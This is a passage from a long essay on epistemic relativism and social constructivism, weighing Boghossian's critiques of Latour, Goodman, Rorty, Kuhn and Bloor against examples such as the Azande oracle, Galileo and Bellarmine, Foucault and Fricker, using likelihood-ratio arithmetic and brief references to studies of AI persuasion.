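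Latour and Woolgar even give defenders of the truth advantage a way to compare evidence. They call a technique "soft" if its results fit dozens of explanations and "hard" if they fit very few. Suppose the true structure would always pass a test, while a wrong structure would pass a soft test half the time and a hard one once in a hundred. Passing then has a likelihood ratio of 2 for the soft test and 100 for the hard one. Building a mass spectrometer and getting chemists to trust it took social effort, but that effort may have made their beliefs about TRF depend on the molecule.

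### Goodman and Rorty

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman reached a similar view through philosophical argument rather than laboratory observation. In *Ways of Worldmaking* (1978) he compared two statements, that the sun always moves and that it never moves. Each is true in a suitable frame of reference, and he denied that there is any fact about how the sun moves independent of such frames. He concluded more generally that people make many worlds by describing them, rather than describing one world in different ways. He later argued that people make stars much as they make constellations, by putting parts together and marking off boundaries.

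Boghossian calls this "cookie cutter" constructivism, as the review in Denver Journal notes. He replies that a cutter needs dough. People chose to group seven stars into the Big Dipper, but they didn't arrange those stars to look like a ladle. Goodman argued that any account of the dough is just another description, and that people always make worlds out of other worlds. He is right that nobody can describe the dough without words, but it doesn't follow that the dough has no shape until somebody describes it.

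Richard Rorty, another American philosopher, wanted people to stop thinking of the mind as a mirror of nature. In his essay *Solidarity or Objectivity?* (1985) he suggested that the desire for objectivity is really a desire for as much agreement as possible among as many people as possible. He also kept a cautionary use of "true", so he didn't simply equate truth with agreement. In this use, a belief may satisfy everyone today and still not be true, because somebody may come up with a better one tomorrow.

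In *Contingency, Irony, and Solidarity* (1989), Rorty wrote that a liberal society is content to call "true" whatever view wins in a free and open encounter. Milton had used almost the same words to predict that truth would win. Rorty's version is true by definition, so it doesn't predict how debates will turn out. Rorty still cared whether people changed their minds through persuasion or force. He could object to the drug salesman who uses fear on moral and political grounds, but not on the grounds that fear leads to the truth less often than evidence does.

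### Three objections to fact constructivism

The Philosophy Now review *Fear Of Knowledge by Paul Boghossian* sets out his objections to the idea that people make all the facts. A 2007 review of *Fear of Knowledge* in *Informal Logic* criticises Boghossian for rarely anticipating his opponents' replies, so each objection deserves the best reply available.

Some facts are older than people. Dinosaurs existed long before societies did, and a society can't bring about something that happened before it existed. Latour sometimes denied facts of this kind. In 1998 he wrote that saying Ramses II died of tuberculosis is as anachronistic as saying he died of machine-gun fire, because Robert Koch discovered the bacillus only in 1882.

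Rorty's better answer was that describing something isn't the same as causing it. He accepted that most things in the universe are causally independent of people. Once people find it useful to talk about mountains, he said, one of the obvious truths about mountains is that they were there before anyone talked about them. Goodman likewise said that people make stars that are older than people, by making a space and time that contain those stars.

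This reply avoids the absurd claim that people caused the past, but it gives up most of what made the view threatening. If people only supply the word "dinosaur" and the rules for using it, they have constructed a classification, as doctors do when they define "stroke". The animals left bones whether or not anyone ever classified them, and those bones can be evidence of what the animals were like. If Goodman means something stronger, that there was nothing for the word to fit until people introduced it, he needs to explain why some descriptions work so much better than others.

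**Some concepts rule out construction.** Electrons are by definition not made by people, so anyone who says they are has misunderstood the word. A constructivist can answer that a concept may fit nothing. The concept of a witch, for example, includes magical powers, which nobody has ever had. Perhaps the concept of an electron includes an independence from people that nothing has, and Latour and Woolgar's account of how statements turn into objects explains why people believe in that independence.

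The answer is good, but it changes the constructivist's position. Someone who discovers that no one has magical powers should conclude that there are no witches, not that society makes them. By the same reasoning, someone who thinks nothing exists independently of people should conclude that there are no electrons. That is a form of scepticism about science, and it needs a different argument from the one about construction.

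**If societies made facts, they could make contradictory ones.** Boghossian opens his book with a dispute over where the first Americans came from. Archaeologists say they crossed the Bering Strait from Asia, while some Lakota say their ancestors came from inside the earth. MacFarlane uses the same case in *Boghossian, Bellarmine, and Bayes* to explain "Equal Validity", the view that science is only one of many equally valid ways of knowing the world. If each society makes its own account a fact, then the ancestors of the Lakota both did and didn't come from Asia, which is impossible.

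A constructivist can answer with Goodman's example of the sun, where two statements appear to contradict each other only because each leaves out its frame of reference. The same is true of the stroke trial, where the contradiction disappears once each speaker says which definition he is using. But the statements about ancestors don't seem to leave out anything similar. Adding "according to archaeologists" and "according to Lakota tradition" produces two true statements about what people believe, but the dispute was about where certain people had been thousands of years ago.

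Boghossian thinks that Equal Validity appeals to people partly because they don't want to treat formerly colonised cultures as inferior. He replies that Equal Validity would also protect the colonisers, since the oppressed couldn't say that the powerful are mistaken either.

### Does relativism refute itself?

Plato accused the relativist Protagoras of refuting himself, and philosophers have repeated the charge ever since. If the claim that all truth is relative is true for everyone, it is an exception to itself. If it is true only for relativists, other people can reject it without making a mistake. As Searle says, Boghossian takes this argument seriously but doesn't think it decisive, partly because most relativists regard it as a logical trick that doesn't affect their insight.

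Boghossian prefers a more specific version. Suppose there are no plain facts about dinosaurs, only the fact that, according to a theory people accept, there were dinosaurs. If it is a plain fact that people accept this theory, then there are plain facts after all, and it would be odd if they concerned people's theories but never animals. If it is not, then the fact is only that, according to a theory people accept, they accept a theory according to which there were dinosaurs, and so on without end. Nobody can state, or even understand, the infinitely long claim that results.

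This argument works against relativism about every fact whatever, but several narrower positions escape it:

- A relativist about one subject can leave her own theory outside it. Someone who thinks that motion is relative to a frame of reference, or tastiness to a palate, can hold that this theory is simply true. MacFarlane has defended a relativism of this kind about taste.
- A relativist about justification can accept that there are objective facts and deny only that any standard for judging evidence is objectively correct. Collège de France's *Rationality, truth and democracy* calls this view less radical and, at first sight, more plausible.
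- A thoroughgoing relativist can accept that relativism is true only from some points of view. The philosopher Steven Hales has argued that this is consistent if she says that every truth is relatively true, not that every truth is false from some other point of view. But she gives an opponent no reason to change his mind.
- Rorty offered no theory of truth that could refute itself. He recommended that people stop asking for one, and a recommendation can be unwise but not false.

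None of these positions implies that people make it true that a drug prevents strokes, so none threatens the truth advantage in the way fact constructivism does. Relativism about justification threatens it differently. Two communities might agree that the drug either works or doesn't, but still have no neutral way to decide what counts as evidence that it works.

### What Latour took back

Latour later worried about who was using arguments like his. *Why Has Critique Run out of Steam?* (Latour, 2004) discusses a Republican strategist who had advised politicians to keep stressing scientific uncertainty about global warming. Latour had spent years showing the uncertainty behind apparently settled facts. He now asked whether he had been wrong to help found this kind of study, and why it burned his tongue to say that global warming is a fact "whether you like it or not".

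*How Critical Theory Learned to Trust the Science*, an opinion article published in Compact after Latour's death in 2022, calls his essay "in effect a self-disavowal". Sassower (2022), in *Why Does Latour the Postmodern Critic Still Matter?*, more cautiously describes it as a moment of self-criticism, which is closer to what Latour wrote. He regretted the habit of debunking and the allies it had attracted, and he blamed critics for treating facts as something to get away from. But he insisted that his own aim had always been to get closer to facts. According to his abstract, critics need a second kind of empiricism, because doubting matters of fact only makes them less able to prove anything. He wanted them to study "matters of concern", meaning facts together with the people, instruments and institutions that sustain them.

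Latour didn't retract his account of how TRF became a fact, and he had said in 1979 that such facts were solid. So the essay is poor evidence that he came to accept facts independent of all human activity. It is also poor evidence that constructivism caused public doubt about climate science, since tobacco companies were raising doubts about the science of smoking in 1954, when he was a child.

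## Are standards of evidence only local?

A relativist about evidence can leave the facts alone and challenge only the doctor's way of judging evidence. If she defends clinical trials by pointing out how well they have worked, he replies that she is using her own standards to approve of themselves. This is a stronger challenge than fact constructivism, because he doesn't have to say anything strange about dinosaurs. The argument has five steps:

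1. Evidence supports a claim only given some epistemic standards, the rules by which people judge what supports what.
2. Nobody can defend a set of standards without using some standards.
3. So no set of standards is objectively correct.
4. People use such standards to tell persuasion from manipulation.
5. So "evidence favours truth" means only that a community's methods favour what it already accepts.

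Step 3 is the core of epistemic relativism. Boghossian's *Epistemic Relativism* divides the view into two claims. The first is that evidence justifies a belief only relative to a system of standards that somebody accepts. The second is that there are several incompatible systems, none more correct than the others. The second claim is essential, because if one system were the correct one, only justification by that system would matter.

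Leiter (2026), in *Boghossian Report, Appiah, and relativism, redux*, quotes Boghossian using "relativism" for a narrower view, that epistemic values always depend on moral or pragmatic ones. The five steps don't depend on that view, because a community could care only about finding the truth and still have its own standards for judging evidence.

### Kuhn and the strong programme

The historian Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that scientists in a field usually share a paradigm, a set of model solutions and assumptions they use to decide which problems matter and what counts as solving one. When two paradigms compete, each side argues from its own, and Kuhn called such arguments circular. He wrote that no standard is higher than the assent of the relevant community. But he later rejected the label of relativist and listed five qualities that scientists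 generally look for in a theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Scientists can weigh these differently, but a theory that contradicted itself and predicted nothing would do badly under any weighting.

The sociologist David Bloor went further in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976), where he set out the "strong programme" for studying science. It has four tenets:

- Causality: sociologists should look for what causes people to hold their beliefs, including causes that aren't social.
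- Impartiality: they should explain true beliefs as well as false ones, and rational beliefs as well as irrational ones.
- Symmetry: they should explain both by the same kinds of cause.
- Reflexivity: they should be willing to explain sociology in the same way.

The symmetry principle is a rule for explaining beliefs, and it doesn't imply that all beliefs have equally good support. In the search for the hormone TRF, Andrew Schally gave up a correct result because he trusted a rival's suggestion, and other chemists accepted the right structure partly because they trusted a mass spectrometer. Trust helps explain both the error and the discovery, but the rival's suggestion was mistaken, while the spectrometer's output depended on the molecule. The sociologist Trevor Pinch describes methodological relativism as the minimum required for this kind of empirical work. An article in Physics World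 likewise treats methodological relativism as an impartial way of studying how knowledge develops, distinct from the philosophical view that truth depends on who interprets a claim.

Bloor and his colleague Barry Barnes also held a philosophical view. In a 1982 essay, they denied that any norms of rationality are context-free, and said that a relativist sees no difference between standards that really are rational and standards that people locally accept as rational. They argued that every attempt to justify a basic way of reasoning, even deduction, already uses it. They didn't derive their view from symmetry. So step 3 depends on the argument from circularity, and a sociologist can follow all four tenets without accepting it.

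Step 1 is true of justification, but a truth advantage also depends on how much more often favourable evidence turns up for true claims than for false ones. In the earlier invented example, trials came out well for 80% of useful drugs and 5% of useless ones. Once people agree on what a good result is, their standards can't change those percentages. Standards matter when the patient asks what she ought to believe after seeing the result. A relativist can say that the answer varies between communities, but drugs that work will still get good results more often.

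### The poison oracle

The anthropologist Edward Evans-Pritchard lived among the Azande of central Africa in the late 1920s. In his 1937 book, he described how they consulted an oracle about matters such as who had bewitched a sick relative. They fed poison to a chicken and asked the oracle to kill it if the suspect was guilty. Then they poisoned a second chicken and asked the oracle to spare it if the suspect was guilty. The verdict was valid only if one chicken died and the other lived. When the tests conflicted, the Azande might blame the use of the wrong poison, a broken taboo or more witchcraft.

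Evans-Pritchard consulted the oracle about his own household affairs and found this as satisfactory a way to run them as any other he knew, but he still thought the oracle didn't match reality. The philosopher Peter Winch objected in 1964 that people decide what counts as matching reality within their own way of life, so Evans-Pritchard had no neutral position from which to make that judgment.

Suppose that the poison kills half of all chickens, regardless of the question asked. Then a quarter of consultations will find the suspect guilty, a quarter will find him innocent, and half will give conflicting results. These proportions are the same for guilty and innocent suspects, so a guilty verdict has a likelihood ratio of 1. The oracle can still settle a quarrel or decide who goes on a journey, as a coin toss could, and that may be why Evans-Pritchard was satisfied with it.

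A believer could object that this calculation assumes the poison can't respond to questions, but he could test whether it can without giving up his standards. He could ask the oracle which of two covered pots contains a stone, and then look. If the oracle were right only half the time over a hundred trials, he would have a reason to doubt it. That reason would depend only on seeing and counting, which he already does when he checks whether a chicken has died.

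He might explain each failure by bad poison or witchcraft. Scientists make excuses too. The researchers Latour watched once blamed an unexpected peak on their instrument, but they could check this excuse by running the sample again or using another machine. If a believer accepts an excuse after every wrong answer and never tests one, no result can count against the oracle, so its successes can't count for much either.

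Evans-Pritchard also reported that the Azande believed sons inherit witchcraft from their fathers. One proven witch should therefore make every man in his clan a witch, but the Azande didn't draw this conclusion. Bloor compared them to people who define murder as deliberate killing but don't call bomber pilots murderers. If he is right, the Azande were making exceptions, as other people do, rather than using an alien logic. Boghossian (2008), in *Replies to Wright, MacFarlane and Sosa*, adds that basic rules of reasoning help determine what people's words mean, which makes a really different set of rules hard even to describe.

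### Bellarmine and Galileo

In 1610 Galileo announced his first discoveries with a telescope, and he later argued that the Earth moves round the Sun. Cardinal Robert Bellarmine, a leading theologian in Rome, warned in 1615 that treating this as a possible truth would make Scripture false. In 1616 the Church suspended Copernicus's book on the subject. Kusch, in *Epistemic Relativism and Pluralism*, describes Richard Rorty's view that the two men had different "grids" for deciding what could be evidence about the planets, and that no considerations acceptable at the time could have settled their dispute.

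Boghossian replies that Bellarmine's standards were mostly the same as everyone else's. Bellarmine relied on his eyes to read the Bible and expected its words to be the same the next day. If he trusted his eyes about clouds but Scripture about planets, he needed a reason for the difference. Boghossian thinks it more charitable to suppose that Bellarmine believed he had ordinary evidence that the Bible was the word of God. In that case, he and Galileo shared basic standards and disagreed about what followed from them.

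Vanrie and Van Dyck (2021) point out in *Boghossian, Bellarmine, and Galileo* that this reply gets some of the history wrong. Bellarmine looked through the telescope, which Boghossian had suggested he refused to do, and also consulted the Jesuit astronomers in Rome. Galileo did not reject Scripture either. Both men held that the Bible could not be wrong, though readers could misinterpret it. They agreed that if someone demonstrated a claim about nature, people should reinterpret any passage that seemed to contradict it, and that if nobody could ever demonstrate the claim, people should believe the Bible.

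According to Kusch, Galileo and Bellarmine disagreed about claims that someone might demonstrate but hadn't yet. Galileo wanted the Church to suspend judgement on these, while Bellarmine wanted it to keep to the literal reading of Scripture. Bellarmine also probably thought that nobody could demonstrate the Earth's motion.

He had a good reason for doubt. Galileo's telescope showed that Venus has a full set of phases, which meant it goes round the Sun. This counted against Ptolemy's system, in which everything circles the Earth. But in Tycho Brahe's more recent system, the planets circle the Sun and the Sun circles the Earth, so it predicted the same phases as Copernicus's, and the likelihood ratio between the two was 1. Galileo knew he had no proof. He wrote that new observations were making Copernicus's position "truer and truer", and in effect asked people to trust that astronomers would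 eventually settle the matter.

Vanrie and Van Dyck conclude that Bellarmine and Galileo had each extended a shared tradition in a rational way, and that no fact made one way more rational than the other. They reject the simpler explanation that the evidence was still too weak. Bellarmine denied that Galileo's observations supported Copernicus at all, not just that they outweighed the Bible, and Galileo similarly denied that the Bible provided independent evidence about the question.

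Later success seems to favour Galileo. In 1729 James Bradley reported a small yearly shift in the positions of stars, which he explained by the Earth's motion. In 1838 Friedrich Bessel measured the parallax of a star, the change in its apparent position as the Earth moves from one side of its orbit to the other. Copernicus's system had implied that stars must show parallax, though too little for anyone in his time to detect.

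Vanrie and Van Dyck answer that appealing to these discoveries begs the question, because only Galileo's procedure allowed future astronomy to decide the matter. They suggest that if the Church's procedure had prevailed, theologians might have gathered more evidence against Copernicus instead. They are right that discoveries made after Bellarmine's death can't show that he was unreasonable in 1616. But later discoveries are evidence about whether a method tends to lead people to the truth, which is a separate question from whether a person was reasonable.

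People also didn't have to abandon Bellarmine's standards to be persuaded. He accepted what astronomers saw, and he agreed that a demonstration should change how people read the Bible. In 1822 the Church allowed Catholics to publish books that treated the Earth's motion as a fact, without giving up revelation. A determined opponent could still say that each star makes its own small yearly movement, but he would have to add these movements after astronomers had measured them. If he saw no advantage in a theory that had led people to expect the shifts, the appeal to success would beg the question against him, but his standards would be much stranger than Bellarmine's.

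### What follows from circularity

Step 2 is hard to deny. Anyone justifying a standard must keep appealing to further standards, argue in a circle, or stop at a standard they haven't justified. But step 3 doesn't follow. A woman can't check her memory without relying on memory at some point, yet her memory may still be reliable.

Boghossian thinks objective standards would be of little interest if nobody could know them. So he argues, as Vanrie and Van Dyck explain, that people have a "blind entitlement" to use the standards they find themselves with, without first proving them correct. They should start to doubt these standards only if they meet a real and coherent alternative with an impressive record of its own. Until then, Boghossian thinks, they may rely on their standards even to justify the standards themselves.

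Vanrie and Van Dyck object that relativists already agree that people may start from their own standards. Relativists deny only that this entitles anyone to call those standards absolutely correct. The objection seems right, since the Azande could claim the same entitlement for the oracle. Blind entitlement gives the doctor an answer to a sceptic who says that she may not use trials at all, but no argument that trials are better than an oracle.

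Kusch makes a similar point with an example from the philosopher William Alston, who argued that people can be justified in believing that God is speaking to them if it seems to them that he is. Alston held that nobody can show without circular reasoning that such experiences are reliable, but that the same is true of sight and hearing. Kusch doesn't accept Alston's principle, but he uses it to show that a thoughtful person could have a basic standard that others lack.

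Kusch also denies that standards are a short list of principles. He argues that Bellarmine's and Galileo's standards each formed a web with their beliefs about physics, theology and much else. He proposes that two such webs are fundamentally different when it is hard to imagine a rational follower of one persuading a rational follower of the other. This usefully describes some disputes, but a person can be hard to persuade and still be wrong. Kusch says that very little strictly follows from his argument, and that relativism seems able to survive Boghossian's attack.

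A circular test of a method can still be informative, but only if the method could fail it. Medical researchers have used trials to study how reliable trials are, found that small ones often exaggerate a treatment's benefits, and then changed their method.

People can also have different standards without all standards being equally good. Boghossian imagines Marco, who believes a claim on weaker evidence than the more cautious Paolo requires. Both may be reasonable. If Marco believes a drug works after one good trial and Paolo waits for two good trials out of two, then with the percentages above, Marco will accept 80% of useful drugs and 5% of useless ones, and Paolo will accept 64% and 0.25%. Marco's standard has the larger truth advantage (75 points against about 64), but Paolo will accept far fewer useless drugs. Which standard is better depends on how harmful it is to accept a useless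 drug compared with rejecting a useful one. But someone who consults the oracle in the invented example will accept useful and useless drugs equally often, so the oracle doesn't help tell them apart, however harmful each mistake is.

### Can a relativist recommend a belief?

Boghossian also argues that relativism makes no sense as an account of justification. When Galileo says that his observations justify believing Copernicus, he is recommending a belief. According to relativism, he should say only that they justify the belief by his own standards. But Bellarmine could agree with that and still reject Copernicus. Boghossian concludes that the relativist has replaced a claim about what people should believe with a description of what some people's standards imply.

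He also objects to the idea that conflicting standards are equally correct. Suppose that, according to one standard, a good trial justifies the belief that a drug works, and according to another, it doesn't. If nothing justifies any belief absolutely, the second standard seems to be right and the first wrong.

A relativist can avoid this contradiction by treating standards as instructions, such as "if a large trial finds a benefit, believe that the drug works". Instructions aren't true or false. But then he has to explain what makes this instruction a standard of evidence rather than some other kind of advice. In *The Case against Epistemic Relativism*, the philosopher Gideon Rosen suggested that a relativist could answer that an instruction is a standard of evidence for someone if she is committed to dropping it should she discover that it is unreliable. Boghossian (2007), replying under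 the same title, pointed out that this gives everyone a natural test of correctness. An instruction is correct only if it is reliable, so conflicting standards are not all equal.

Reliability in this sense is close to what a truth advantage measures. Kusch would answer that people can test reliability only by relying on their other beliefs and standards, and that they may not agree on what it means to track the truth. This limits how people can find out which standards are reliable. But unless facts are relative too, one standard can lead to true beliefs more often than another even if no one has found this out.

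Another option is to keep one universal rule and let it give different results for different people. Boghossian compares this to etiquette. Slurping noodles is rude in some countries and polite in others, but the rule "follow the local custom" applies everywhere. Bayes's rule is similar if people may start with any credences. Boghossian thinks this version of relativism is coherent but implausible, because it allows even the craziest beliefs to count as justified.

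It is also the version that threatens persuasion by evidence least. Suppose Galileo starts with a credence of 0.5 that the Earth moves and Bellarmine with 0.001, and both accept that a discovery has a likelihood ratio of 100. The discovery raises Galileo's credence to 0.99 and Bellarmine's to 0.09. A second, independent discovery of the same strength raises Bellarmine's to 0.91. If he instead thinks the ratio is 1, no number of such discoveries will change his credence. So different starting credences only delay agreement here, but disagreement about what bears on the question can prevent it.

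### Disagreements without shared standards

The philosopher Robert Fogelin argued in 1985 that people can't resolve deep disagreements by argument. As Aikin and Talisse explain in *Deep Disagreements*, he thought an argument can succeed only if people share a background of beliefs, values and ways to resolve disputes, and in a deep disagreement they share no such background. His examples included abortion. He ended with Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that "at the end of reasons comes persuasion", by which Wittgenstein meant something like a missionary converting people who don't share his beliefs.

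*Resolution of Deep Disagreement* (Henderson, 2020) distinguishes two readings of Fogelin. Epistemologists have usually taken him to mean that some principles are so basic that nobody can argue rationally about them. Richard Feldman replied that people can assess such principles as they assess other claims, and that suspending judgement can rationally resolve a dispute. Scholars of argumentation have usually taken Fogelin to mean that the two sides lack common ground. This reading seems more plausible, but common ground is a matter of degree. People who disagree about an oracle, for example, may still agree about how to count its mistakes.

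If two people shared no standards of evidence, giving evidence would achieve nothing, whether the conclusion was true or false, so its truth advantage would be about zero. Aikin and Talisse describe the pessimist's view that such disputes are decided by who has better propaganda, more money or better weapons.

The conspiracy experiments suggest that many disputes aren't this deep, since GPT-4o lowered people's belief in a theory by arguing against it. But Costello and colleagues included only people who were unsure about their theory. Someone certain that every official source is lying may have very different standards, and the experiments can't show how they would respond.

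### Who wrote the answer key?

To measure a truth advantage, researchers need to know which conclusions are true. A relativist can object that the researchers decided this by their own community's standards. How strong this objection is depends on how the researchers' judgments about what is true could be wrong.

Random mistakes in a key make a truth advantage look smaller. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and a persuader succeeds 10 percentage points more often with the true one. If the key is wrong about one question in twenty, at random, the researchers will measure an advantage of 9 points. In general,

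measured advantage = true advantage × (1 − 2 × error rate)

Mistakes that follow accepted opinion are worse, because they can lead researchers to measure a truth advantage that doesn't exist. Suppose a persuader succeeds with 60% of accepted claims and 40% of unaccepted ones, whether or not they are true. If researchers test equal numbers of each and label the accepted claims true and the unaccepted ones false, they will measure a truth advantage of 20 points. The actual advantage is 16 points if nine in ten labels in each group are correct, and zero if only half are.

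The conspiracy experiments are exposed to this problem. The automated fact-checker that classed nearly all the theories as false probably relied on much the same kinds of published source as the models that did the persuading. The truth constraint is exposed too, because GPT-4o could follow it only by judging for itself what was accurate. In 1955, the claim that tobacco companies were secretly working to mislead the public about cancer might have looked like a conspiracy theory. A model trained on that year's newspapers and told to be accurate might have argued against the claim, and a fact-checker trained on the same newspapers might have counted that argument as a success for truth.

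Someone who believes in objective standards can also worry that a fact-checker is biased, so the worry doesn't require relativism. It also doesn't affect every result equally. Believers and sceptics can both check whether a model has invented a document, so the findings about fabricated evidence are safer than the verdicts on whole theories.

The physics and probability questions that Jones and colleagues used are much safer. Anyone who doubts that the water level falls when a rock is thrown from a boat can put a stone in a bowl, float the bowl in a bucket of water, mark the water level, and then move the stone into the water. People can often check the answer to a probability puzzle by playing it out a few hundred times and counting the results. These checks also depend on standards, since people have to trust their eyes and their counting, but the Azande and Bellarmine also trusted their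 own eyes and counting.

The results also count against step 5. Most students in a preliminary test got the canoe question wrong, so the answer marked correct wasn't the one most people already accepted. The same is true of the card problem that few students solved alone but most groups solved together. Most of the people who changed their minds weren't physicists or logicians, which is a problem for a relativist who says those experts are the relevant community.

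Experts' methods can also overturn their own beliefs. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because irregular heartbeats often came before sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of these drugs, and reported in 1991 that 63 of the 755 patients who took them had died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo. The doctors' own methods supported the conclusion that the drugs increased deaths, which many of them hadn't accepted and can't have wanted.

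### If no standard is objectively correct

Even if a relativist is right about step 3, the theorem that evidence raises a hearer's credence in the truth on average still holds. It covers only what happens to someone who updates by Bayes's rule and knows how likely each report is, so the relativist can accept it and still deny that everyone ought to update this way.

The results for questions with checkable answers also survive relativism. In the experiments of Jones and colleagues, LLMs persuaded people of right answers more often than of wrong ones. A relativist can say that this result justifies a belief about persuasion only by the standards of people who trust experiments, but the same limit applies to his own evidence that the Azande consulted oracles. The advantage that Costello and colleagues found with a truth constraint is harder to defend, because someone who rejects the fact-checker's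 standards can call it an advantage for accepted opinion.

Step 4 raises a different problem. The definition of manipulation assumes that evidence deserves a certain weight, and if step 3 is right, there is no objective fact about what that weight is. But the definition can use the hearer's own standards instead. The patient whom the salesman frightens with a story about a stranger's collapse doesn't believe the collapse shows whether the drug works. If she noticed that the story had made her more confident in the drug, she would think she had made a mistake, so the salesman has manipulated her by standards she accepts. Likewise, a diviner who lies about which chicken died deceives his client by the client's own standards.

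This substitute doesn't cover a man who sincerely accepts the oracle and is persuaded by a friend who consults it honestly. By the man's own standards, nobody has manipulated him, even if the verdict has nothing to do with the truth. The doctor could say that her trials lead people to true beliefs more often than the oracle does. But if step 3 is right, she could not add that he is objectively unreasonable to prefer the oracle. She would have to find a test that he already accepts, such as the two covered pots, and hope that he agrees to look.

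## How trust and power decide which evidence is heard

For evidence that a drug prevents strokes to persuade a patient, somebody has to pay for a trial, a journal has to publish it, and she has to believe the doctor who tells her about it. These conditions depend on society, even though the drug's effect doesn't. A person can accept this without being a relativist about facts or standards. The conditions are still a problem for persuasion by evidence, because even a method that favours truth can't help a claim that nobody tests or a speaker whom nobody believes.

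### Taking people's word for it

Philosophers use "testimony" for anything a person learns from someone else's word, not just what witnesses say in court. People know their own date of birth this way. A researcher running a clinical trial relies on nurses to record who had a stroke, and her readers rely on her report. In *Behind the Screens*, William Lynch (2021) argues that knowledge spreads mainly through deference to experienced members of one's own group, and that the other ways it spreads build on this.

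David Hume thought people should trust a report only as far as experience shows that such reports tend to be true. Thomas Reid replied that children would never learn anything if they followed this rule, and that people may believe a speaker unless they have a reason not to. On either view, a patient who hears two doctors disagree about a drug usually can't compare their evidence, so she judges which doctor is more trustworthy.

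Judging sources can work well. Alvin Goldman pointed out that someone who knows no astronomy can still check whether an astronomer's predicted eclipse happens. But most clues about a speaker, such as a degree or a colleague's praise, are themselves testimony. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls a group an "echo chamber" when its members have learned to distrust everyone outside it. If they expect outsiders to lie, a true report from an outsider won't persuade them.

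Some evidence suggests that hearing outside sources can make people's beliefs more accurate. Holman (2020), in *STS, Post-truth, and the Rediscovery of Bullshit*, cites a finding about listeners to Rush Limbaugh, a conservative American radio host who told them not to trust the mainstream news. Those who followed more of that news anyway had fewer distorted beliefs. The news may have corrected their beliefs, or they may have been less distrustful to begin with.

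### Foucault's regimes of truth

The French philosopher Michel Foucault gave the best-known account of how power affects what people accept as true. In an interview printed in *Power/Knowledge* (1980), he says that every society has a "régime of truth" with five parts:

- the kinds of statement it accepts as true, such as reports of clinical trials
- the mechanisms it uses to tell true statements from false ones, such as a regulator's review
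- the ways it approves or penalises each
- the techniques it values for finding the truth, such as assigning patients to treatments at random
- the status of the people who say what counts as true, such as professors of medicine.

(The medical examples are not his.) He adds that in Western societies the accepted form of truth is scientific, and that a few large institutions, including universities, the army and the media, largely control its production.

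This is hard to dispute as a description. On the stronger, relativist reading, a claim is true because powerful institutions back it. Foucault encourages this reading when he says that truth "is already power". But in the same answer he explains that by "truth" he means the rules by which people separate true from false, together with the power they attach to what they call true, rather than the truths that people might discover. Under this definition, "power produces truth" means only that power produces the rules for sorting claims. The philosopher Don T. Deere similarly describes him as asking which practices a regime requires and which discourses it accepts.

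Foucault (1971), in *Orders of Discourse*, describes how prohibitions limit what people may say, especially about politics and sexuality. He also discusses Gregor Mendel, who published his laws of inheritance in 1866 and was mostly ignored by biologists until 1900. Foucault says that Mendel spoke the truth but wasn't "within the true" of the biology of his time. This counts against the relativist reading, in which truth is whatever a regime accepts, because Foucault calls Mendel's laws true even though biologists hadn't yet accepted them.

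Power can also make a regime better at finding the truth. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, the US Congress required manufacturers to show that their drugs worked, not just that they were safe. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then reviewed about 3,400 products already on sale and judged roughly 1,000 of them ineffective. Companies had been selling these legally, and stopping them took a change in the law.

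Foucault accepted that nobody can free truth from all power, but he wanted to detach it from particular forms of domination. In this account, he doesn't say which regimes are better at telling true claims from false ones. To find out, someone would have to compare how often each regime accepts true claims and how often it accepts false ones, as with the two drug laws.

### Good evidence from a speaker nobody believes

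The philosopher Miranda Fricker examines how power affects whom people believe. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), she defines testimonial injustice as giving a speaker less credibility than he deserves because of prejudice about his identity, such as his race or sex. A patient who distrusts a good doctor because of a misleading newspaper article makes a mistake but doesn't do the doctor this kind of injustice.

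Fricker's main case comes from Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Tom Robinson, a Black man in 1930s Alabama, is on trial for raping a white woman, Mayella Ewell. Her bruises are mostly on the right side of her face, which suggests a left-handed attacker. Tom's left arm has been useless since a childhood accident, and Mayella's father is left-handed, but the white jury convicts Tom.

Suppose bruises like these are four times as likely if her father beat her as if Tom did. A juror who starts with a credence of 0.5 in Tom's guilt should drop to 0.2. A juror who starts at 0.99 because Tom is Black drops only to 0.96. Both jurors weigh the bruises correctly, but the second had no good reason for his starting credence. In the novel, Tom's own testimony also counts against him. He says he helped Mayella because he felt sorry for her, and the court is offended that a Black man would pity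 a white woman.

This is fiction, so it can't show how often such things happen, but we can calculate the effect on a truth advantage. Suppose a speaker answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time. A hearer who knows this, and starts at 0.5, will move to 0.9 or 0.1 depending on the answer, which gives a truth advantage of 0.64. A prejudiced hearer who thinks the speaker is right only 55% of the time will move to 0.55 or 0.45, and the advantage falls to 0.08, even though the speaker is just as reliable.

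Fricker also describes harms that a record of the conversation wouldn't show. People may never ask for the opinion of someone they expect to be unreliable, or a speaker may lack words for what she knows. Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s because a professor kept touching her, and then struggled to explain her reasons when she claimed unemployment benefit. The term "sexual harassment" came into use only when she and other women began to campaign against it.

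None of this makes truth relative. The jury does Tom an injustice partly because he is telling the truth and the jurors have good evidence of it. Fricker criticises writers who reduce reason to power, because they can no longer distinguish what people have reason to think from what power makes them think.

She proposes that hearers learn to notice and correct for their prejudices. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson replied in 2012 that people are bad at noticing their own prejudices, and that institutions need to change as well. That seems right, especially since a well-meaning juror can't make up for missing testimony from a witness nobody called.

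### Claims that never get a hearing

Drug companies have little reason to pay for trials of treatments they can't patent. Suppose a disease has 100 possible treatments, of which 50 work. Companies can patent 40 of the 100, and 20 of those work. As in the earlier example, trials come out well for 80% of useful treatments and 5% of useless ones. If companies test only the 40 they can patent, doctors will accept 16 useful treatments and one useless one. They will be right about nearly everything they prescribe, but 30 of the 50 useful treatments will never be tested.

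Among the treatments that companies test, the truth advantage is 75 percentage points. Among all 100 treatments, it is 30 points, because doctors accept 32% of the useful ones and 2% of the useless ones. Nobody has lied or hidden a result. When a salesman reports selectively, a suspicious patient can sometimes work out what the missing results were, but she can't do that here because nobody ran the missing trials.

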